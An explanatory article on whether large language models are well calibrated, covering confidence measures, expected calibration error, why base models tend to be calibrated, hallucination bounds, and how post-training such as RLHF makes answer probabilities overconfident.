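# Are Large Language Models Overconfident or Well Calibrated? Why Studies Disagree

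## What calibration is, and the opposing claims about it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An LLM's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so it would be useful to have an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Researchers can get such an estimate from a model in several ways, and they call it the model's confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident if it is lower.

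Published results disagree about whether LLMs are well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" after the first stage of its training and less so after the later stages. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence chat models state in writing is typically better calibrated than their internal probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that LLMs are, "like people,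 too sure they are right".

Progress in the models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two papers from the spring and early summer of 2023 both covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and both asked the models to state their confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that findings "remain mixed".

### Tokens, probabilities and kinds of model

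An LLM works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.85 to "Canberra", 0.10 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.05 to everything else. The software around the model picks one token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

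The step from scores to probabilities matters for calibration, because it contains an adjustable setting. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the first gets a probability of 0.88. At a temperature of 2 the probabilities flatten and it gets 0.73; at 0.5 they sharpen and it gets 0.98. The first token stays ahead in all three cases, so the model's preferred answer is the same, and yet its apparent certainty has gone from under three quarters to nearly total.

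A next-token probability describes how text is likely to continue, not whether the text is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word can have a high probability because it fits the words before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give an answer a probability of 0.36. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower probabilities, whether or not they are correct.

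Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this, which is one reason calibration researchers like them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses the usual set-up. The prompt shows a question with four lettered options and ends with "Answer:", and the researchers record the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The questions come from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, which OpenAI also used for its GPT-4 result.

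The kind of model being tested also matters. Developers first train a network on a large body of text to predict the next token, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so when given an exam question, it may produce an answer or just as easily another exam question. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

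Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the assistant to give answers the second model scores highly. A chat model, which many papers call an "instruct" or "instruction-tuned" model, is a post-trained model that answers without a long reasoning phase. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are examples.

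Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are post-trained models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, often reconsidering steps along the way. Zeng and colleagues write that developers can make one by fine-tuning a model on long chains of thought from a stronger reasoning model or by using reinforcement learning that rewards good outcomes on reasoning problems. Developers often fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning. Base, chat and reasoning models can therefore share an ancestor, so researchers can compare models within one family to see how a training stage affected calibration while holding much else fixed.

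### Four kinds of confidence

Papers on calibration use the word "confidence" for at least four different measurements.

- Answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the token or tokens of an answer, such as the 0.85 for "Canberra" above.
- P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the word "True" when the researchers show it a proposed answer and ask whether that answer is correct.
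- Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, so that seven "Canberra"s in ten attempts make a confidence of 0.7.
- Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is a percentage or a phrase such as "very likely" that the model writes out as part of its response.

The four numbers need not match. A model could give the letter B a probability of 0.99, choose B in nine samples out of ten, and write "I am 80% sure". If 80% of the answers it gives with these confidence levels are right, its stated confidence is well calibrated, but its letter probability and sampling frequency are overconfident, even though the model and the questions are the same.

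### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The standard formal definition in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Calibration is perfect when

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

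A model is well calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. The idea is older than neural networks and is easiest to understand through weather forecasting. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on roughly 70% of them.

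Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. No single answer can show that a model is miscalibrated, unless the confidence was exactly 0 or 1, because answers given with 70% confidence should be wrong three times in ten. Calibration also depends on the questions, since the probability in the formula is taken over a population of them. The same model, with its confidence read in the same way, can satisfy the definition on one set of questions and fail it on another, so calling a model "well calibrated" without specifying the set is, strictly, incomplete.

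In practice nobody has enough answers at exactly 0.80, or exactly 0.81, to check the definition directly. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as everything between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A plot of these pairs is a reliability diagram, also known as a calibration plot. Confidence usually runs along the horizontal axis and accuracy up the vertical one. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one sags below it, and an underconfident one rises above it. (Some writers swap the axes. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, place overconfidence above the diagonal, which is correct only with confidence on the vertical axis.)

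*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes such a diagram for practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. In the bin where GPT-4's average confidence was 96%, 93% of its answers were right, which puts the point just below the diagonal. At a similar confidence, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right, so its point is far below the diagonal.

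A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn. A large dip may come from a bin with only six answers, while the bin with most of the data lies on the diagonal.

Their paper also describes an earlier reversal similar to the present one. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way classification tasks. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues compared a small, older image classifier with a much deeper modern one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. So the claim that neural networks are well calibrated was a fair summary in 2005 but no longer was by 2017.

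### Expected calibration error

A diagram is hard to put in a results table, so most studies reduce it to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues credit it to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. With $n$ answers sorted into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The formula averages the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

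Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 80 of those are right. It gives the other 100 at 60% confidence, and 60 of those are right. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.80 - 0.90| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.05 + 0 = 0.05$$

A model that is perfectly calibrated on half of its answers and off by 10 percentage points on the rest has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05. The ideal is zero. Using stated confidence, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.024 for GPT-4 on trivia questions, and Zeng and colleagues measured 0.760 for a 14-billion-parameter chat model on competition mathematics.

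ECE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, because the formula ignores signs. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. In the example above, this is 0.75 minus 0.70, or 0.05, which equals the ECE because the model is not underconfident in either bin. If 70 of the 60%-confidence answers were right instead, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so overconfidence would be zero. But the ECE would double to 0.10, because the model would be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. A study that reported only the difference between the averages would miss this miscalibration.

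The formula also leaves the analyst to choose the number of bins and where their edges fall. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces this ambiguity to the original 2015 definition, and researchers have proposed several variants of ECE.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets half of its answers right and assigns 50% confidence to each, all its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.50, so the ECE is zero. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options. In Pavlovic's example, seven images in ten show a cat, and a classifier that labels every image "cat" at 70% confidence, regardless of its content, also has an ECE of zero.

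A model can also be very accurate but badly calibrated. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer 60% confidence is underconfident. Whether a model is overconfident or well calibrated therefore does not show how good its answers are.

The 50% model lacks discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 50% model scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. A model that is also right half the time, but gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, has a perfect AUROC of 1. A cutoff between those two values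 would separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But the model is very overconfident, because its average confidence is 92.5% and its accuracy is 50%.

The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model scores zero only if it gives full confidence to every right answer and none to every wrong one. The 50% model gets $0.5^2 = 0.25$ on every question, an unimpressive score even though its ECE is perfect.

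### The parts of a calibration study

Set side by side, the five opening claims turn out to come from rather different measurements.

| Source | Models | Confidence | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Mainly base models | Answer probability | Multiple choice, many subjects |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 before and after post-training | Answer probability | Part of MMLU |
| Tian and colleagues | Five chat models | Stated confidence, against probabilities estimated from samples | Trivia, school science, common misconceptions |
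| Xiong and colleagues | Five models, mostly chat | Stated confidence | Common sense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, law, ethics |
| Michael and colleagues | Six chat and five reasoning models | Stated confidence | Six sets, from science trivia to logic problems for law-school applicants |

Each column is a choice made before any results came in. The first is the model and its training, which may be text prediction alone, post-training into a chat model, or further training to reason at length or to state its confidence. The second is the method of measuring confidence. The third is the set of questions, which may be easy or hard and may or may not be multiple choice.

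The metric is also a choice, though the table has no column for it. A study can show that one kind of confidence is *better* calibrated than another by comparing their errors, even if both are large. Showing that a model is overconfident requires knowing whether its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and ECE doesn't give the direction of the error.

The remaining part arises outside the study, when other people repeat the finding in a citation, headline or conversation and can easily leave out its conditions. Kadavath and colleagues chose a title about models that mostly know what they know, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues chose one about models overconfident in their own responses. Someone who knows only these titles can't tell which kind of model each team tested or how it measured the model's confidence.

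## Why base models are often well calibrated

After each prediction in training, a base model receives a small correction that depends on how much probability it gave to the token that came next. The formula that scores these probabilities tends to make the model well calibrated, even though it is never asked to state its confidence.

### What log loss rewards

Training adjusts a base model to reduce its average log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

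Suppose some token follows a certain kind of context 60% of the time, and the model cannot tell these contexts apart, so it gives the token the same probability $p$ in all of them. If everything else counts as a single alternative, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p)$$

The loss is 0.696 at $p = 0.7$ and 1.848 at $p = 0.99$. Its minimum is 0.673, at $p = 0.6$. For any frequency, the loss is lowest when the probability equals the frequency, so overconfidence and underconfidence both raise it. A score that counted only correct first guesses would give a model the same mark whether it assigned the right token a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

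Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a compact version of the argument for whole texts. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. At $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

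$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$

where $\hat{p}(A)$ is the total probability that the model gives to the set and $p(A)$ is the share of real text that belongs to it. If the model gives the set 0.7 and the real share is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. A systematic gap between probability and frequency is therefore an improvement that training has left unmade. This version checks the match at one threshold only, so, as the paper notes, it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

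The argument holds only if the loss is low on new text, because a network can also lower its training loss by memorizing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models track the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers focus on the error rate and often keep training while the loss on new images gets worse.

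### From tokens to whole answers

Well-calibrated tokens do not guarantee well-calibrated answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated at the level of tokens but mostly produce gibberish. The same answer can also be worded in several ways, each with its own probability. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

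Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple group answers by meaning so that differences in wording don't matter. They sample 50 answers to a question at a temperature of 1, reduce each to a short standard form, and put equivalent answers together. A simple program can do this for mathematics, and they use a second language model for other questions. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so this is a kind of sampling agreement. The model counts as right if the largest group's answer is correct.

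An extension of the log-loss argument explains why the sizes of such groups should match how often they are right, even though nothing in next-token training refers to them. Suppose that on the questions where a model's largest group has a share of 70%, that group is right only 60% of the time. On each of these questions, multiplying the probability of every wording in the largest group by 0.643 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the group's share to 60%. This reduces the average loss on these questions by 0.023, exactly the saving from moving $p$ from 0.7 to 0.6 in the example above. The adjustment depends only on the model's confidence, so it doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

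In general, let $c(x)$ be the share of the largest group for question $x$, and let $\tau$ be any rule that turns a confidence into a number between −1 and 1. The reweighted probability of an answer string $z$ is

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c(x))} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the largest group} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no choice of $\tau$ lowers its expected log loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers that loss by much.

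This equivalence is a theorem about all models, trained or not. To conclude that real base models are calibrated, one must also assume that training finds improvements of this kind. The paper conjectures that if a model could easily learn a change that lowers its loss, it will have learned it during pretraining. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports this conjecture by showing something similar for an idealized training process that finds the best network of a given size.

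The reweighting must also be easy to learn, which isn't obvious, because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers a little less likely, it must adjust the probabilities of first tokens such as "Paris", "It's" and "The". The size of the adjustment depends on how often the model would end up answering "Paris", which it must estimate before writing anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at every point in the answer, a small addition to the network can carry out the reweighting. This shows that a network could represent the change simply, but not that training would find it.

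In theory, then, a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it can't predict the correct answer. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but may not be for a problem that takes a page of working. The paper therefore predicts worse calibration when models reason step by step, and its results confirm this.

The researchers tested the condition by training small add-on networks for five base models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each add-on had to reproduce the spread of the model's final answers to grade-school mathematics problems, given only the question. Where the add-on came close, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This is a correlation on a single dataset, but the theory predicts it. The test can also identify models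 that are likely to be calibrated without using an answer key.

### Base models on open-ended questions

The main experiment covered base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, in over 650 evaluations. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, put five worked examples in every prompt, and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought.

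Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought. Answering in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as one would expect if calibration applies to an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident on the same questions. The SimpleQA result is perhaps the most informative, because a model that gets few of these questions right can be calibrated only if its answers to the same question vary widely.

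Nakkiran and colleagues also found no correlation between calibration error and a model's accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power went into training. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

In these results, accuracy is measured on the most common of 50 answers, so someone who draws a single answer may get a different one. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. The paper names TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions, as a case where base models might well be miscalibrated.

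### Lettered options and their limits

Three years earlier, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had trained four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, and tested them on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They used the probability a model assigned to a letter as its confidence in that answer. Because a single token stands for the whole answer, the answer's wording no longer affects its probability, and next-token calibration and answer calibration become nearly the same.

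In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests. They were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic problems they found difficult, and even on TruthfulQA, which Nakkiran and colleagues single out as a likely exception. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory concerns answers that a model has to produce itself, whereas these models could see the true answer among the options, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Calibration improved when the prompt included five solved examples and, in almost all cases, as model size increased.

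The good results depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped substantially. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it, and putting as many as 20 examples in the prompt did not help. Judging that none of the options is right calls for something closer to an absolute judgement of truth than comparing concrete answers does.

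Asking about one proposed answer at a time gave better results. The researchers took the correct option and a random wrong option from each BIG-bench question, and asked the model whether each was true or false. The largest model was quite well calibrated on this task, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. But when the model judged its own sampled answers without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration considerably, but had less effect on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

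A model's own samples may be harder for it to judge because they are answers it already finds plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily sort smaller models' samples into right and wrong than their own. So even before post-training, the same model may look well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by its letter probabilities and badly calibrated when they use P(True).

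### Does size matter?

The two papers appear to conflict on how model size affects calibration. Kadavath and colleagues have the cleaner comparison, because their four models belong to one family and had the same training on 850 billion tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues pooled models from different developers and used accuracy in place of scale, which could obscure a trend within a single family. Still, their models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, which suggests that good calibration does not require tens of billions.

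The two papers measured different kinds of confidence, which probably explains much of the disagreement. To answer from a lettered list, a model has to connect each letter with the text beside it and avoid favouring one letter regardless of the text. Larger models are likely to be better at this. Sampling a short answer to a trivia question after five examples demands less. If so, size helps a model express its uncertainty through letters, but a small model can still have a sensible spread of short answers. Neither paper tests this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier findings of improvement with scale concerned next-token probabilities in multiple-choice questions, and they say only that they see no such improvement for their own kind of confidence.

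### Pre-trained models that were badly calibrated

Some well-known papers found that "language models" or "pre-trained models" are poorly calibrated, and a reader could easily mistake them for refutations. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and described the answer as "a relatively emphatic no". In one of their examples, a model completing the sentence "Oxygen and sugar are the products of" gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00, both rounded to two decimal places.

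Their models were mostly unlike those in the later papers. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text rather than continue it. Before any training on questions, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 31% of the main multiple-choice set correctly, with an ECE of 0.231. Most of the analysis concerns UnifiedQA, a version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on a range of question-answering datasets. It answered 77% correctly, with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder test, its accuracy was 44% and its ECE was 0.222.

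GPT-2, an ordinary next-token predictor, is a counterexample. Without fine-tuning, the 0.7-billion-parameter version tested got 27% of the main set right, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, and its ECE was 0.244. Log-loss training did not guarantee good calibration on a task the model could barely do, with confidence measured this way.

Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by calculating the probability of each option's full wording and dividing it by the total for all the options. In a question about somebody who had practised for months for a driving exam, the correct option "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while the synonym "dedicated" would have got 0.94 if it had been offered instead. Confidence measured this way depends partly on whether the question writer happened to choose the word to which the model gives the higher probability.

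Wording was not the main trouble, though, as their own repairs show. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option lowered the ECE of one fine-tuned version on the harder test from 0.144 to 0.122. Simply flattening the probabilities with a higher temperature lowered it to 0.075. The larger problem was that the model put most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1. (On size, Jiang and colleagues agree with Kadavath and colleagues: the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an ECE of 0.067 on the main set, against 0.095 for the smaller one.)

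Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how calibration changes during fine-tuning. They further trained T5 and RoBERTa, an older model trained to guess hidden words in a text, on classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. At first, accuracy and confidence rose at different speeds, so the ECE fluctuated. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, so the ECE grew. They conclude that pre-trained models do not learn to become calibrated in training.

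In their results on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a fine-tuned T5 was right 86.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94.9%. On HANS, a related dataset that it had not trained on, accuracy fell to 55% but confidence fell only to 92%. On ANLI, another such dataset, it was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 86%.

In this literature, a model called "pre-trained" may also have had further training. Chen and colleagues measured RoBERTa and other models only after training them further for the task. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) tested RoBERTa before that step, on its original task of predicting hidden words, and found it well calibrated. Full fine-tuning then lost much of what had made it well calibrated. This fits the log-loss argument, including its weak point. Fine-tuning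 typically uses a small set of labelled examples, and once the model gets nearly all of them right, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more certain, even if the loss on new examples rises.

Fine-tuning does not always harm calibration. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) reported that RoBERTa and the similar model BERT, fine-tuned on three language tasks, were calibrated on test questions from the same source as their training data. Calibration seems to depend more on how much fine-tuning a model gets, and how closely the test resembles the training data, than on whether the model was fine-tuned at all.

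Chen and colleagues also dispute that larger models are better calibrated. They point out that the evidence for this came from BIG-bench, where accuracy was still far from its ceiling, so larger models had room to gain accuracy along with confidence. On the easier task of sorting Yahoo questions by topic, where accuracy had levelled off, a larger model gained only confidence, and its ECE rose. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that the larger versions of five fine-tuned models of this generation usually had a slightly higher ECE on familiar data and a lower one on unfamiliar data.

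Chen and colleagues also report that average confidence in wrong answers rises steadily with size and training, and they treat this as miscalibration in itself. This is weaker evidence than the growing ECE, because a perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 95% confidence also has an average confidence of 95% in its wrong answers. High average confidence in wrong answers shows poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, and the model may or may not be miscalibrated as well.

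The older results therefore do little to weaken the case that base models are often well calibrated, although GPT-2 is a reason for caution. They do rule out the broader claim that any model pretrained as a language model will be calibrated on every task.

### Calibrated models still produce falsehoods

A base model can be well calibrated and still be unreliable. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated base model must generate falsehoods at a predictable rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

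The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. However large the training text, it will leave out some of these facts, and new text will keep mentioning them. A standard estimate that goes back to Alan Turing is that the share of mentions in new text that concern unseen facts roughly equals the share of mentions in the training text that concern facts seen exactly once. If half of the lunches in the training text appear only once, about half of the lunches in new text will be new to the model.

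A model whose probabilities match the frequencies of real text must therefore give a good deal of probability to lunches it has never read about. It has no means of telling the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, since for every lunch that took place there are countless combinations of person, food and restaurant that did not. Nearly all of that probability lands on fictions. In symbols,

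$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

where a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. For the lunches, a calibrated model would be making things up about half the time.

The bound does not apply to some kinds of fact. Models have no statistical reason to get arithmetic wrong, because it follows rules they can learn. Nor do they have one to invent the titles of published papers, because most real titles appear many times in the training text. When models make these errors, Kalai and Vempala look for other causes, such as limited capacity. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under the weaker of the assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound is uninformative.

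Calibration in this theorem also means comparing the probability that a model will *generate* a statement with how often the statement occurs in real text. The studies of multiple-choice and sampled answers instead compare confidence in an answer with the chance that the answer is correct. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 as an illustration, but acknowledge in the caption that those plots measure a different kind of calibration. A base model that is well calibrated on MMLU therefore doesn't necessarily meet the theorem's condition.

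Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This cut false statements by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, in experiments that also included fine-tuned language models. Here worse calibration made the output more truthful, as the inequality allows.

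Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They also show that a system can avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. For example, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. But it is badly calibrated as a model of language, because people's writing contains much besides those replies.

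A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unreliable. For example, a model with no information about a person can give each day of the year a 1/365 probability of being their birthday. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated because each date will be right for about one such person in 365. But if the model has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and its answer will be worded just like one about a well-documented birthday such as Einstein's.

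Repeated sampling can reveal the uncertainty in a model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement between the dates is good reason to distrust them, but someone who asked only once would not have seen it.

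## What post-training does to answer probabilities

Log loss makes a base model's probabilities match frequencies. Much of post-training instead scores whole responses by how good they are, and the probabilities that maximize this score are no longer the calibrated ones.

Suppose that, as far as a model can tell from its training, answer A to a certain kind of question is right with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. A base model reflects that split. It gives A a probability of 0.8, and in repeated samples it answers A about four times in five. Now suppose developers give the model one point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is

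$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

The average reward keeps growing until $q$ reaches 1. Keeping the 80:20 split earns 0.68 points per question, while answering A every time earns 0.80. After enough training, the model gives A a probability close to 1, but A is still right only 80% of the time. A researcher who uses the answer probability as the measure of confidence will find the model overconfident by about 20 percentage points, even though it has lost no knowledge and its answers are more likely to be right than before.

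### Saying an answer and thinking it true

In 2023 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, offered an explanation for GPT-4's loss of calibration. He argued that most agents' probability of saying "yes" differs from the probability they assign to yes being correct, and that base models are unusual in that the two match. If answer A has an 80% chance of being right, someone asking the question usually wants to hear A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than B one time in five.

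One reply was that the two probabilities differ only because of the reward developers chose. A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, gives the best expected score to whoever reports their true probability. If RLHF amounted to a proper scoring rule on factual questions, and the training questions were varied enough, the probability of saying A would stay at 0.8. Christiano accepted that RLHF probably isn't such a rule, because learned rewards make poor quantitative trade-offs.

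The reply is mathematically correct, but it describes a reward that ordinary RLHF doesn't offer. The people who compare responses see only the text. An "A" looks the same to them whether the model gave it a probability of 0.8 or 1, so their judgements can't reward the better-calibrated probability.

In practice the probabilities need not go all the way to 1, because RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If $\pi_0$ is that earlier model, $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise is

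$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of responses, so that the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. Suppose people always prefer the right answer, and the reward model can't tell better than the original model which questions are the exceptions. A then wins 80% of the comparisons, its odds are 4 to 1, and its reward is higher by $\ln 4$. The model's own odds on A also started at 4 to 1, and training changes them to

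$$4 \times e^{(\ln 4)/\beta} = 4^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2/3$ the odds become $4^{2.5}$, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. Lowering the temperature also raises the odds to a power, so in this simple case RLHF has the same effect on the answers. A weaker penalty sharpens the distribution further. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting in some methods, the odds at the optimum would be over four million to one, although training may stop well before that.

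### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known measurement comes from the GPT-4 report. OpenAI recorded the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A to D on part of MMLU, and found an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. On the calibration plot, the base model's points lie almost on the diagonal. Many readers of the plots mistook the answer probabilities for percentages that GPT-4 wrote.

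GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after post-training on the multiple-choice questions in a collection of exams. The sharpening argument predicts this, because sharpening changes how much more probable the top answer is than the others, but not which answer is on top.

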